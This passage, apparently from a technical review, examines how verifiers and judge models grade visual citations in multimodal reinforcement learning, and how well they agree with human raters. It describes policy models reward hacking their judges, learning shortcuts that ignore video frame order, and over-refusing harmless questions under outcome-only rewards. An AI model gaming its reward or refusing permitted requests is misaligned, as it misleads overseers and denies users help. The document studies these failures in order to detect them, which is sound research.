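Correlation measures how closely a verifier's overall scores follow people's. Pearson's coefficient is 1 if the two sets of scores rise together in a straight line, and 0 if they have no linear relation. Spearman's coefficient uses only the rank order. Neither changes when a constant is added to every score, so a verifier that scores every response 0.2 too high can still have a correlation of 1. The concordance correlation coefficient (CCC) also drops when the verifier's scores differ from people's in average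 or spread.

Agreement beyond chance corrects accuracy for matches that would happen by accident. The usual measure is Cohen's kappa, where $p_o$ is the observed share of matching verdicts and $p_e$ is the share expected by chance:

$$\kappa = \frac{p_o - p_e}{1 - p_e}$$

Suppose a person and a judge each accept 90% of a set of claims, but the judge chooses which ones to accept at random. They still agree on 82% of the claims, and kappa is 0.

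Whole scores can match perfectly even though many single verdicts are wrong. Take five responses with ten claims each. In every response, the verifier rejects two claims that people accept and accepts two that people reject:

| Response | Claims people accept | Claims the verifier accepts | Matching verdicts |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | 8 | 8 | 6 |
| B | 7 | 7 | 6 |
| C | 5 | 5 | 6 |
| D | 3 | 3 | 6 |
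| E | 2 | 2 | 6 |

The correlation is 1, but 20 of the 50 verdicts are wrong, and the verifier accepts 10 of the 25 false claims. Accuracy is 60% and kappa is 0.2.

These errors do no harm if the scores are used only to rank the responses, because they cancel out. But they matter a lot to a reader who wants to know whether there really was a wooden spoon. They also cancel out less reliably in short responses, such as the cooking response, which has only one frame description.

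### SER's judge and three raters

Xia and colleagues compared SER's judge with people on 750 citations from V-STAR. The raters were three graduate students from their own lab. For each citation they saw the frame with the box drawn on it, the crop, the question, the model's response, the reference answer and the name of the object. Each rater gave one letter from A to E for relevance and box quality together, and the researchers averaged the three ratings. They also compared both sets of scores with intersection over union (IoU):

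| Comparison | Pearson | Spearman | CCC |
|---|---|---|---|
| Judge and people | 0.71 | 0.68 | 0.69 |
| Judge and IoU | 0.26 | 0.15 | 0.08 |
| People and IoU | 0.17 | 0.10 | 0.05 |

A correlation of 0.71 means the judge's scores account for about half of the variation in people's ratings. The CCC is nearly as high, so the judge's scores can't have been much higher or lower than people's ratings on average.

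The 0.71 correlation is hard to interpret because the paper doesn't report how well the raters agreed with each other. If any two of them correlated at 0.6, a judge that perfectly matched their shared opinion would correlate at about 0.90 with their average rating. If they correlated at only 0.3, that maximum would be 0.75, close to what SER's judge achieved. The raters were colleagues from one lab, so they probably agreed more than strangers would. They also used the judge's grading scale and, like the judge, knew the reference answer, which could bias both the raters and the judge.

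### What the low correlation with IoU means

Human ratings and IoU measure different things, which could explain the correlation of 0.17 that Xia and colleagues see as evidence that overlap is a poor reward. Suppose the question is what a man is holding, the answer is a red cup, and the model draws a neat box around the man. SER's grading scale treats the man as secondary evidence, so a rater following it should give the box a B, worth 0.82. The box's IoU with the cup might be 0.05, even with both measures working as intended.

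The result also depends on which reference box a citation is compared with. V-STAR has reference boxes for particular objects during particular events. If a response cites a different object or moment, there may be no suitable box. The paper doesn't explain how overlap was calculated in such cases. If many of them counted as 0, that alone could have made the correlation low.

The two measures must be at least partly related, since adding the judge's reward in training more than doubled box overlap on V-STAR. In a fairer test, people would grade only how well each box fits the named object, and their grades would be compared with the box's IoU against a box drawn around the same object in the same frame.

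So the study gives good reason not to use overlap with one annotated box to measure whether a region is useful evidence. But because each rater's single letter combined location with relevance, the study gives little reason to think that IoU measures location badly, or that the judge, despite its 0.71, measures it well.

### MuRGAt's score and its parts

Wan and colleagues collected responses from four models to 20 questions, ten from each of two video benchmarks. Annotators labelled all 80 responses at every stage of the MuRGAt procedure. The researchers calculated human scores from those labels, then measured how closely automated scores followed them.

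For comparison, they had Gemini-3-Pro rate the responses in three simpler ways. It gave each response one overall rating from 1 to 5, or separate ratings for coverage, precision and recall, or those three ratings for every sentence. The table gives Pearson correlations with the human scores:

| Method | Coverage | Precision | Recall | Whole score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| One overall rating | 0.38 | 0.39 | 0.43 | 0.35 |
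| Three ratings per response | 0.58 | 0.32 | 0.49 | 0.45 |
| Three ratings per sentence | 0.76 | 0.54 | 0.50 | 0.58 |
| MuRGAt | 0.97 | 0.65 | 0.59 | 0.86 |

The stepwise procedure is clearly better than one overall rating, but much of its advantage probably comes from coverage. Once a language model has decided which sentences are checkable, a program can measure coverage without the video. Precision and recall depend on what the cited segments show or what people say in them, and on those measures MuRGAt is only about 0.1 ahead of the per-sentence ratings. The final score multiplies citation quality by coverage, so it can follow people's scores closely even when the verdicts on evidence are mediocre. Coverage alone would therefore have been a useful baseline.

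MuRGAt therefore shows the pattern from the five-response example in practice. Its overall score correlates at 0.86 with human scores, although the model that checks its citations has an F1 score of only about 73 on individual verdicts.

The sample is also small, at 80 responses. Spearman's coefficient was 0.84, and resampling the responses gave a 95% interval of 0.74 to 0.91. This treats the responses as independent, but each question has four of them, so the real uncertainty is probably larger. Wan and colleagues also drew smaller samples, of 30 and 50 responses, and found about the same median. That suggests a few unusual responses don't account for the result, but it can't show how the score would perform on new questions.

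Kappa, which corrects for chance agreement, helps in judging the human labels. The annotators agreed 86.1% of the time on whether citations supported a fact. If each accepted between 30% and 70% of the facts, kappa would be about 0.7, which is respectable. They agreed 73.7% of the time on whether a fact was checkable. If each called 85% of the facts checkable, chance alone would produce 74.5% agreement and kappa would be slightly negative. The paper gives only the raw percentages, so the checkability labels could be much less reliable than they look.

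### Agreement within one group of responses

Both studies compare items that differ a lot. In MuRGAt's human labels, average scores range from 5.6 for Qwen3-Omni-Instruct on Video-MMMU to 59.9 for Gemini-2.5-Flash on WorldSense. A verifier can correlate well with human scores on such data by separating strong models from weak ones and easy videos from hard ones.

In training, the verifier compares one model's responses to the same question, which usually differ much less than the responses in the study. If the verifier's errors stay the same size while the true differences shrink, its correlation with people's scores falls. If people's scores are exact, the verifier's errors are unrelated to them, and responses in a training group vary half as much as those in the study, a correlation of 0.86 falls to 0.64 and one of 0.71 to 0.45. The real spread within groups could be more or less than half,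 so a verifier meant for training should be compared with people on groups of responses to the same question.

### No human check of Argos

Tan and colleagues report no comparison between Argos's verdicts and people's. They also don't give an error rate for the points that pass the mask test, or for GLM-4.5V's verdicts on frame descriptions and video segments. Their evidence that Argos works is indirect, mainly better benchmark results for models trained with it.

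SER's judge is InternVL3-8B, which received the reference answer, and MuRGAt relies on Gemini models, so their results don't show how well GLM-4.5V performs its task in Argos. It could do better or worse than those models. Having two people label a few hundred claims would measure its performance fairly well, and would take far less work than collecting the training data did.

### Judging without the image

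A judge can also agree with people without making much use of the image. Zou, Sridhar and colleagues (2026), in *When Vision-Language Models Judge Without Seeing*, gave models a question about an image and two answers, and asked which answer was better. They compared the choices with people's preferences, then removed the image and repeated the test. The difference in accuracy is what they call the image reliance score. The table shows results for four of the models on the MLLM-as-a-Judge benchmark:

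| Judge | Accuracy with the image (%) | Without the image (%) | Image reliance |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 66.5 | 65.5 | 1.0 |
| Gemini-2.5-Flash | 66.9 | 64.9 | 2.0 |
| Llama-3.2-Vision-90B | 65.3 | 62.5 | 2.8 |
| LLaVA-1.6-34B | 59.0 | 60.0 | −1.0 |

On a second benchmark, VL-RewardBench, the image added 1.9 to 4.0 points.

Image reliance is the percentage of a judge's verdicts that the image corrected minus the percentage it made wrong. If the image corrected 15% and made 14% wrong, the score would be 1 point, even though the image had changed 29% of the verdicts. A low score therefore shows that the image didn't help much overall, but the judge may still have used it.

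The second measure, informativeness bias, explains more. Zou and colleagues had GPT-4o decide, without the image, which answer in each pair was more informative, meaning more helpful, relevant, deep and detailed. As a judge, GPT-4o agreed with people on 85.3% of the pairs where they preferred the more informative answer, but on only 26.3% of the rest. Guessing would have given 50% in both groups. The bias is the gap between the two rates, which was 59.0 points for GPT-4o and 40.6 points for Gemini-2.5-Flash.

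In one example, a model judges two answers to a question about the name of a park. One answer correctly says that the image doesn't show the name, and the other gives an invented name and places it on a bench. The model prefers the answer with the invented name, although when asked the question directly, it says the name can't be determined.

The benchmark hides much of this problem because the less informative answer is preferred in only 32% of the pairs. When the researchers balanced the two kinds of pair, the judges' accuracy fell to around 55%. Length explains only part of the bias, since GPT-4o's gap was still 44.6 points among pairs with answers of similar length.

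In the paper's remedy, the judge corrects both answers against the image, merges them into one reference and then compares each answer with it. This raised GPT-4o's overall accuracy to 75.8%. On the pairs where people preferred the less informative answer, accuracy rose from 26.3% to 45.3%, which is still below chance.

### From comparing answers to checking one frame

Part of this bias toward informative answers comes from the task. The usual prompt for comparing answers lists depth and detail as criteria alongside accuracy, so a more detailed answer has a legitimate advantage. Under Argos's prompt for frame descriptions, the judge decides only whether one frame supports one description. It has no second answer to prefer, and each added detail is something else the frame could contradict. The bias should therefore matter much less, and GPT-4o's 26.3% can't be used to estimate how well GLM-4.5V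 judges single frames. The bias is a more direct concern for overall ratings of long responses, such as the 1-to-5 rating that did so badly in the MuRGAt comparison.

The tendency to decide from the text could carry over. "The cook is holding a red bowl" is believable for almost any cooking video, so a judge could accept it without checking frame 20 properly.

An experiment with single images comes closer to this situation. In *Do Multimodal LLMs See Before They Read?*, Lai and Huang (2026) asked six models about 499 images that each showed something unusual, with and without a false sentence describing what one would normally expect. GPT-5.1 scored 26.3% with the image alone and 7.9% when the false sentence was added.

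The other five models, by contrast, scored 6 to 44 percentage points higher with the false sentence than without it, probably in part because the prompt containing the sentence also included an instruction to prioritize the image. The sentence may also have drawn their attention to the relevant part of the picture. The source of the false sentences also affected the scores. When GPT-4o wrote them for a subset of 100 images, GPT-5.1 scored 68.0%. The task also differs from verification because the models had to answer a question, not decide whether the sentence was true.

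A second result is more useful for designing a verifier. Lai and Huang split the task into two requests. In the first, the model described what the image showed in relation to the question. In the second, it used that description and the sentence to give an answer. They ran this once with the false sentence present from the start and once with the sentence withheld until the second request:

| Model | Sentence present from the start (%) | Sentence withheld at first (%) |
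|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.1 | 63.7 | 84.2 |
| Gemini 2.5 | 81.8 | 86.4 |
| Qwen3-Thinking | 75.6 | 80.0 |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 71.7 | 79.9 |
| Qwen3-Instruct | 64.5 | 68.0 |
| Kimi-K2.5 | 64.0 | 58.8 |

Withholding the sentence helped five of the six models. A verifier could do the same by asking the judge what the cook is holding in frame 20, and only then comparing the reply with "a red bowl". Withholding it didn't help Kimi-K2.5, so the change is worth testing on the actual judge before adopting it.

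### When the judge shares the model's mistakes

A judge is least useful when it makes the same mistakes as the model it checks. Argos runs this risk because GLM-4.1V wrote most of the first-stage training examples and GLM-4.5V, from the same family, helped filter them.

Suppose GLM-4.1V writes 1,000 frame descriptions, of which 200 are false. Half of the false ones contain mistakes that GLM-4.5V also tends to make, and GLM-4.5V accepts 80 of those 100 but only 10 of the other 100. It has filtered out more than half of the false descriptions, but 80 of the 90 that remain (89%) contain shared mistakes. The policy model learns these mistakes, and when it repeats them in reinforcement learning, GLM-4.5V is again the judge and is likely to accept them.

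These numbers are invented, and nobody has published the real overlap between the two GLM models' errors. Some of the training examples came from Gemini-2.5-Flash, which should reduce the overlap a little. Points are also less affected because a separate detector checks them, although that detector makes its own errors when objects are absent.

Evidence from 2026 is mixed on whether judges favour models from their own family. Koyama and colleagues found favouritism within some model families, but Wan and colleagues found no such bias in MuRGAt, which uses Gemini models to grade responses from two Gemini and two Qwen models. MuRGAt ranked the four models in the same order as people did. The gap between the best model, a Gemini, and the worst, a Qwen, was 23.4 points, compared with 24.4 in the human scores. A strong preference for Gemini should have widened that gap, so the result is fairly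 good evidence against such a preference.

Another of their checks is less convincing. With Gemini-3-Pro as the only judge, Gemini-3-Pro's own responses scored 40.0 and Gemini-2.5-Flash's scored 44.7, which the paper presents as a sign that the judge doesn't favour itself. But people also scored Gemini-3-Pro lower, at 33.0 against 40.9 when averaged over the two benchmarks. The judge gave its own responses 7 points more than people did, and the other model's about 4 points more. With 20 responses per model, this 3-point difference could easily be chance, but it points towards favouritism.

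A judge from another model family isn't necessarily better. When GPT-5.2 replaced the Gemini models in MuRGAt's first two stages, the correlation with human judgments fell from 0.86 to 0.76. That test couldn't show whether an independent judge would check the evidence better, because a Gemini model still did the checking.

### Testing a grader by changing the claim

Anyone who can run a verifier can test it by changing one thing about a claim and running the check again. A good starting set is a few hundred claims that the verifier passed and that people have confirmed. The cooking response would allow these tests:

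| Test | Example | Expected result |
|---|---|---|
| Swap the image | Replace frame 20 with a frame from another cooking video | "The cook is holding a red bowl" fails |
| Shift the timestamp | Cite frame 30 for the bowl, or frames 28 to 34 for the tomatoes | Both claims fail |
| Shuffle the frames | Reverse frames 21 to 27 | "Adds diced tomatoes" fails, but "a pan is on the stove" still passes |
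| Insert a false detail | Change the red bowl to a blue one, or label a point on the tongs "wooden spoon" | The changed claim fails |
| Replace the judge | Use a model from another developer | Most verdicts stay the same |

The replacement image should resemble the original. A picture of a beach would make the test too easy, because almost any judge can tell that it contains no cook. A person also has to confirm that the replacement has no red bowl. The share of verdicts that change is more useful than the net change in accuracy, where errors in opposite directions can cancel out.

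Shifting the timestamp is a useful test only for things that change during the video, and both small and large shifts are worth trying. Citing frames 24 to 30 for the tomatoes tests whether the judge checks where the event starts and ends. In SER, only the judge could penalize the shift, because the time weight gives full credit to any frame the policy model received.

Reversing the frames is usually a clearer test than shuffling them at random, because some neighbouring frames in a random order may still show tomatoes going into the pan, while the reversed sequence shows them coming out. Claims that don't depend on order serve as a control. If a judge rejects those too when the frames are reversed, it may just be reacting to unnatural motion.

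Tests that add false details need a control too. If the judge rejects "a red bowl with a chipped rim", it may have detected that the rim is intact, or it may tend to reject longer descriptions. Adding a true detail of similar length to the same claim separates the two explanations. Rerunning some claims unchanged shows how much verdicts vary by chance.

If a grader wrongly passes 10 of 100 altered claims, the 95% interval for its false-pass rate is roughly 6% to 17%. If it wrongly passes 40 of 400, the interval narrows to about 7% to 13%, which is precise enough to tell a good grader from a poor one but not to distinguish two similar graders.

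These tests will probably make a grader look better than it is. A policy model tends to make errors that are plausible given the image, such as mistaking tongs for a spoon. These are harder for the grader to catch than calling a plainly red bowl blue, which a policy model is unlikely to do. People should therefore also label a sample of the policy model's own claims, including ones the verifier passed.

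Replacing the judge can mislead for a similar reason. Suppose two judges are each wrong about 20% of claims. If their errors are unrelated, they disagree on 32% of the claims and are both wrong about 4%. If they disagree on only 10%, they are both wrong about 15%. Close agreement can mean that the judges share their errors, so people need to label some of the claims the judges agree on as well as those they disagree on.

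Xia and colleagues also tried Qwen2.5-VL-7B as the judge in place of InternVL3-8B. They report accuracies of 62.7% and 63.0% on VideoMME, a benchmark of multiple-choice questions about videos. This comparison doesn't show whether the two judges gave the same grades to the same citations. They also trained the policy model from Qwen2.5-VL-7B, so this judge is among the most likely to share the policy model's mistakes.

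## What happens when a model is trained on the score

Tests like these measure a grader's errors on responses a model writes before training. Training on the score changes those responses, which changes how often the grader makes each kind of error.

Suppose that 2% of a policy model's responses include a point on a look-alike object, such as a point labeled "wooden spoon" on a pair of tongs, and that the detector accepts it. The extra accepted point gives these responses a slightly higher score than the others. If each training update raises the odds of such a point by 10%, the share of responses with one reaches 12% after 20 updates, 71% after 50 and 98% after 80. Argos's reinforcement learning ran for about 80 updates. A check of the detector on the original responses would have found this error in only 2% of them.

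GRPO can reinforce a small grading error as strongly as a large one because it divides each score's difference from the group mean by the group's standard deviation. If seven of eight responses score 0.50 and the eighth scores 0.55 because of a grading error, the eighth has an advantage of about 2.6. It would have the same advantage if it scored 1.00.

Training makes a verifier error more common only if the policy model already writes responses that trigger it, at least occasionally, and can learn to write them more often.

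### What the grounding reward adds in Argos

The best reason to reward grounding is that citations get worse when training rewards only the answer. Tan and colleagues trained two models from the same starting point on a small set of counting questions, one with Argos and one with a reward for correct answers alone. They tested both on 1,500 examples from a different dataset. The answer-only model's grounding accuracy fell quickly, and its answers got worse too. Grounding accuracy here is most likely Argos's own score, which would favour the model trained on it, but that can't explain why the other model declined. Xia and colleagues got a similar result when they measured overlap with annotated boxes. After they removed the judge from the reward, the trained model's overlap was lower than the untrained model's.

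The answer-only model lost its grounding even though it had started from carefully filtered examples. The filter kept about 3.1% of the generated reasoning, but it also required a correct answer, so that figure doesn't measure how often the citations were accurate. Some of the discarded responses were probably fine, since detectors and judges also reject some true claims. About 85,000 examples remained for the first stage of training, and reinforcement learning used another 4,500.

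The evidence that the grounding reward improves answers is much weaker. Tan and colleagues trained three models on about 1,500 examples, first with all three rewards, then without the reasoning-quality reward, then without the grounding reward as well. The table shows their results in reverse order, so that each column adds one reward (all figures are percentages):

| Benchmark | Answer only | With grounding | Change | With grounding and reasoning quality |
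|---|---|---|---|---|
| BLINK | 55.8 | 56.9 | +1.1 | 57.6 |
| MindCube | 36.3 | 36.3 | 0 | 37.2 |
| CV-Bench | 77.5 | 76.9 | −0.6 | 79.5 |
| CounterCurate | 82.5 | 81.9 | −0.6 | 81.9 |
| HallusionBench | 48.0 | 48.7 | +0.7 | 49.1 |
| SugarCrepe | 86.7 | 87.5 | +0.8 | 88.0 |
| EB-Alfred | 13.1 | 14.0 | +0.9 | 14.3 |
| EB-Habitat | 18.4 | 17.8 | −0.6 | 18.8 |

The grounding reward raised scores on four benchmarks, lowered them on three and left one unchanged, for an average gain of 0.2 points. The reasoning-quality reward added 0.8 points on average, although Argos normally gives it a tenth of the weight.

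Differences this small could easily come from chance. EB-Alfred, a test of household planning, has about 300 tasks, so the gain of 0.9 points on it amounts to three tasks. The final Argos model, trained on three times as many examples, scored 56.0% on BLINK, 1.6 points below the small model with the same rewards. The ablation used only images, so it didn't test the rewards for frame descriptions or video segments. None of the eight benchmarks measures whether citations are accurate.

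Argos's most striking gain seems to come mainly from the first-stage examples and the answer reward, not the grounding reward. The final model scored 85.3% on CounterCurate, a test of spatial relations such as left and right, compared with 61.4% for the original Qwen model. But the answer-only model in the ablation reached 82.5%. The grounding score may still have helped when Argos filtered the first-stage examples.

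### When SER's judge got more weight

Xia and colleagues trained three models with different weights for the answer score and the judge's score in SER's reward, and tested them on V-STAR. The format weight was always 1, and the overlaps are for questions that ask for the time first:

| Answer weight | Judge weight | Correct answers (%) | Overlap in time (%) | Overlap of boxes (%) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
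| 1 | 0.5 | 59.1 | 27.4 | 18.5 |
| 1 | 1 | 59.7 | 26.4 | 0.5 |
| 2 | 0.5 | 61.6 | 27.9 | 30.7 |

Doubling the judge's weight almost eliminated the overlap of boxes. Accuracy rose slightly, so a researcher who monitored only accuracy would have missed the drop in overlap.

Xia and colleagues compare this to reward hacking, in which a model raises its score without doing what the score is meant to measure. They suggest that the model learned to draw boxes that the judge scored highly but that didn't fit the reasoning. That is plausible, but the paper doesn't report the judge's scores for this run, which would show whether the model had exploited the judge (scores rose while overlap collapsed) or training had broken down (scores fell too).

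Most of the boxes must have missed the object, been very small or been unreadable, because oversized boxes alone would overlap with it more. A box around the entire frame has a 10% overlap with an object that fills a tenth of it, far above 0.5%. V-STAR requires boxes as an answer, while the judge grades the boxes in the reasoning, so the model may have started writing its final boxes in a format that the benchmark couldn't read.

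SER's answer reward counts overlap with annotated boxes, where these exist, as well as correct answers, so doubling its weight also doubled a direct reward for accurate boxes. The improvement to 30.7% therefore doesn't show that a stronger reward for correct answers alone keeps citations accurate. In the three runs, overlap was higher when the answer reward had more weight relative to the judge. That suggests using a judge's score to supplement annotation and giving it a low weight, though three runs are too few to find the best ratio.

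### Rewards that a model learned to exploit

Yao, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *Multimodal Reward Hacking in Reinforcement Learning*, compared rewards of different quality on the same task. They trained Qwen3-VL models of four sizes to answer harmless questions about images and refuse dangerous ones. The rewards worked as follows:

- The outcome-only reward depended on whether the model refused. Refusing a dangerous question earned 3 points and answering it lost 3. Answering a harmless question earned 1.5 and refusing it lost 1.5.
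- The answer-aware reward gave this decision less weight and added points for words shared with a reference answer.
- The evidence-aware reward also gave points for mentioning things from a list of what the image contained, and deducted points for words found in neither the list nor the reference answer.

Under the outcome-only reward, a model scores higher on average by refusing whenever the chance that a question is dangerous exceeds one in three. For questions labelled ambiguous, refusing always earned more than answering.

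A larger model, Qwen3-VL-235B, evaluated the results but played no part in training on this task. It counted a response as reward hacking if, for example, it refused without need, ignored the image or fell back on a stock phrase. The table shows the percentage of such responses to clearly harmless or dangerous questions:

| Model size (parameters) | Outcome-only | Answer-aware | Evidence-aware |
|---|---|---|---|
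| 2 billion | 42.6 | 25.5 | 27.7 |
| 4 billion | 33.2 | 16.6 | 20.0 |
| 8 billion | 19.1 | 14.5 | 17.2 |
| 32 billion | 18.3 | 11.9 | 14.1 |

With ambiguous questions included, the rate for the smallest model under the outcome-only reward rose to 48.1%.

The evidence-aware reward, a crude grounding score, is the most relevant to visual citations. Adding it made the results worse at every size, probably because it counts words without checking how the response uses them. The reward grows with the square root of the share of listed things that the response mentions, so naming one of them earns half as much as naming four. A response can earn some of this reward by refusing to help and then adding that the image contains knives.

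The increases are small. On 320 test questions, 2.2 percentage points is about seven responses. But scores increased in all four models, so the effect probably isn't due to chance.

On questions about charts, where the researchers replaced the word count with a judge, the evidence reward lowered the hacking rate from 10.0% to 8.5%. They conclude that visual evidence helps when the verifier is reliable and hurts when it isn't. The experiment doesn't establish this, because they tested the word count and the judge on different tasks. The same judge also scored the chart answers in both training and evaluation, so the model could have lowered its measured hacking rate by learning what that judge accepts.

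Yao and colleagues also argue that training creates new failures rather than just leaving old ones in place. Their main evidence is that failures were often more common among responses whose training reward had risen, but this doesn't show that the starting model had handled the same questions well. Comparing responses before and after training is more convincing. Even for the 32-billion-parameter model, the evaluator rated 54.9% of responses lower after outcome-only training. With the answer-aware reward, this fell to 26.4%, and the average rating improved slightly.

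The training algorithm affected the hacking rate too. In a stress test, a single refusal sentence earned 5 points and almost everything else lost 1. The hacking rate was 48% to 53% with GRPO and 67% to 68% with RLOO, which compares each response with the average of the others. With DAPO, a variant of GRPO, the rate was 67.2% in the smallest model and 45.5% in the 8-billion-parameter one. Few real rewards are this easy to exploit, so the algorithms may not rank the same way with a verifier like Argos.

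### A penalty for ignoring the order of frames

A reward for answers alone can also teach a model to rely less on the video. Xu (2026), in *When Does a Video-Language Model Stop Watching?*, trained Qwen3-VL-8B on questions about videos and tested it on 640 others about the order of events. The model saw each test question twice, once with the frames in order and once with them shuffled. If its answer stayed the same, that suggested it hadn't used the order.

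With the answer-only reward, about 75% to 78% of answers stayed the same during the first 16 training steps. The share then jumped to about 91% by step 24, and a second run with a different random seed followed nearly the same path.

To counter this, Xu subtracted a penalty of strength $\lambda$ whenever the model answered correctly and gave the same answer after shuffling. With $a$ for a correct answer, $f$ for a valid format and $h$ for a correct answer that didn't change, each either 0 or 1, the reward was

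$$r = 0.9a + 0.1f - \lambda h$$

The first four columns below come from the paper, and the last is the difference between the two before it. All figures except $\lambda$ are percentages, measured once training had levelled off:

| $\lambda$ | Same answer after shuffling | Correct | Correct and the same | Correct and changed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 91 | 82 | 78 | 4 |
| 1 | 67 | 61 | 47 | 14 |
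| 2 | 48 | 55 | 38 | 17 |

As the penalty increased, fewer answers stayed the same after shuffling. Xu interprets the lost accuracy as accuracy that had come from the shortcut. But accuracy fell by 27 points, while correct answers that depended on the order rose by only 13 points.

The reward may explain much of the loss. At $\lambda = 1$, an answer that stays correct after shuffling gets a reward of 0, while a wrong answer in a valid format gets 0.1. So if a single frame is enough to answer the question, the model gets a higher reward for a wrong answer than for a correct one. At $\lambda = 2$, the reward for the correct answer drops to −1.

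The test can't show whether the model learned to follow events, because the penalty and the test use the same shuffling. A model could do well on both by recognising that motion looks unnatural and changing its answer. A high share of unchanged answers also doesn't mean that the model ignored the video. Without the penalty, it answered at least 78% of the questions correctly from shuffled frames, which it could have done using the objects and people in them. Testing it on blank frames would help show whether it used the frames or guessed from the question.

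Xu also found that the penalty worked better when introduced early. Fifty steps with $\lambda = 1$ lowered the share of unchanged answers to 60% when they began before the jump, but the share stayed between 78% and 88% when the penalty began after it. In a model trained with the same penalty from the first step, the share still rose to about 89% before falling to 67%. An early start therefore doesn't reliably prevent the shortcut, but a model can unlearn it with enough training.

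### What a gate can prevent

Argos gives no credit for citations if the final answer is wrong. This gate stops a policy model from neglecting hard questions and earning reward for easy citations instead. Tan and colleagues' ablation removes individual rewards but not the gate, so it doesn't measure how much the gate helps.

The gate doesn't separate good citations from bad ones when the answer is correct. If all eight responses in a group are correct, their answer scores cancel out when GRPO subtracts the mean. The grounding score and the small reasoning score then determine which responses the model learns from, even if those scores differ only slightly between responses. Grading errors therefore have the most influence on questions the model can already answer, which become more common as training succeeds.

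A verifier could limit this by ignoring differences in the grounding score smaller than the grader's usual error. It could also skip the grounding reward for groups whose scores are all nearly equal.

### Penalties and strict instructions

A model can still learn a known trick during training even if the judge is told to penalise it. SER's judge was already instructed to mark down oversized boxes before the overlap collapsed. The evidence-aware reward in Yao and colleagues' study already deducted points for unsupported words.

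Penalties that a program calculates from annotations have better support. In *PointRL*, adding checks on the number of points and on duplicates improved pointing accuracy. Without annotations, a program could still compare the area of a box with the area of the detector's mask, and merge claims that repeat the same object in the same frame. None of these checks uses a judge, so the policy model can't raise its score with output that misleads one.

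*Video-FLAIR* (Kulkarni and Fazli, 2026) penalises citations in responses that don't need them. Its model learns to choose between answering directly, reasoning briefly and reasoning at length, and a direct answer loses points if it contains tags for objects, boxes or times. The main ablations remove the verifier's whole score, not this penalty alone, so the penalty's effect isn't clear.

Strict instructions to a judge can also target the wording of a response. *Vero* (Sarch, Cai and colleagues, 2026) trained models on 600,000 examples of visual tasks, using a text-only judge to rate open-ended answers from 1 to 10. The judge is instructed to penalise responses that praise or comment on themselves, so a sentence such as "this description is accurate and complete" should lower the rating. The five models that had already been through post-training improved by 2.9 to 5.4 points on average over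 30 benchmarks, but these gains come from the whole method and don't show what the instruction contributed.

The instruction also can't make a text-only judge check a visual claim. Vero uses a program for those checks, comparing the model's boxes with annotated boxes and testing whether a click lands in the right region. Limiting the judge to what a program can't check is probably a stronger protection than the wording of its prompt.

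### Updating the verifier

A verifier with fixed weights has fixed weaknesses, and the policy model has the whole of training to find them. *Video-FLAIR* updates its verifier, Qwen3-VL-8B, every 100 steps. The verifier scores how well the times and regions in a response match the video and whether the reasoning fits the visible evidence. For each update, Kulkarni and Fazli take the responses with the highest and lowest total rewards in each group, form up to 2,000 pairs, and train the verifier to prefer the higher one. The table shows accuracy in per cent on three benchmarks:

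| Verifier | MMMU | EMMA | Video-MMMU |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 54.1 | 25.7 | 55.5 |
| Never updated | 53.8 | 26.1 | 55.3 |
| Updated every 100 steps | 54.5 | 27.3 | 56.9 |

Training with the fixed verifier worked about as well as training without one. Training with the updated verifier gave better results on all three benchmarks, up to 1.6 points above training without one. Since these benchmarks have reference answers, the gains can't come from the model just learning to score well with the verifier. But the benchmarks don't measure citation quality, and the table gives only one result for each version.

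The way the pairs are chosen could also make the verifier worse at checking citations. Because the total reward depends mostly on the answer, the update teaches the verifier to prefer a response that answers correctly but cites the wrong frame over one that cites the right frame but answers incorrectly. The verifier may gradually learn to grade answers instead of evidence. When both answers are correct, the verifier's own score can decide which response ranks higher, and the update then reinforces any mistake in that score.

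Having people label some of the citations would avoid both problems. Even a few hundred labels per update would give the verifier information that its own scores don't contain.

### A grader kept out of training

A separate grader that never contributes to the reward can detect exploitation but can't prevent it. In Yao and colleagues' study, the smallest model's outcome-only reward rose throughout training, which alone would have looked like success, but the separate evaluator's rating of its responses fell by 0.98 on a ten-point scale. Checking SER against V-STAR's annotated boxes similarly revealed a collapse that the share of correct answers did not show.

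Sarch and colleagues use Qwen3-32B as the judge both in training and on benchmarks that need a text-only judge. Improvements on those benchmarks could therefore partly reflect this judge's biases. Most of their other benchmarks have reference answers and don't have this problem.

For a verifier like Argos, the separate grader could compare points with human-drawn masks, and a judge model from another developer could check the frame descriptions and video segments. The graders used for training and the separate ones need to make different errors, because an error they share would raise both scores. Researchers also have to limit how they use the separate grader. If they save 50 versions of a model and keep the one it rates highest, they also select for the grader's errors, though much more weakly than training on its scores would.

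The checks have to be frequent. In Xu's experiment the shortcut formed within about eight steps, and Argos's whole reinforcement learning stage lasted about 80 steps, so a test every 100 steps would be too late for both. A few hundred responses per check should be enough to catch a large change.

People should also label some of the responses with the highest training scores, because responses that exploit the verifier's errors are concentrated there. Suppose 5% of responses exploit an error and all of them score in the top tenth. A random sample of 100 responses would contain about 5 of them, while a random sample of 100 from the top tenth would contain about 50.

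## Whether a correct citation shows what the answer was based on

Even if every grader worked perfectly, an accurate citation wouldn't show how the model arrived at its answer. A cited region, frame or segment supports a statement if it shows what the statement describes. The model used it only if the answer depended on what it shows, so a citation can support a statement that the model reached some other way. The model can also use a region, frame or segment that doesn't support its statement.

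The distinction comes from research on models that answer questions from text passages and cite them. Wallat, Heuss and colleagues (2024), in *Correctness is not Faithfulness in RAG Attributions*, call a citation faithful only if the passage supports the statement and also had a causal effect on it. Suppose a model learned in training that the capital of Germany is Berlin. It can write "Berlin" first and then cite any passage that supports the answer, which Wallat and colleagues call post-rationalisation. The citation is correct, and it looks the same as one from a model that took the answer from the passage.

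In the cooking video, if the model guesses "tomatoes" and attaches frames 21 to 27 afterwards, those frames support the answer, but the model didn't use them to reach it. If the model instead reads "tomatoes" on a tin in frame 8, infers that the cook adds them and cites frame 8, it did use the frame it cites. A verifier should still reject that citation, because the frame shows nothing going into the pan and so doesn't support the answer.

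A paper that reports "faithfulness" may have measured whether the cited evidence supports the answer or whether the model based its answer on that evidence. *EG-VQA* (2026), a video benchmark, defines "evidence faithfulness" only in the first sense.

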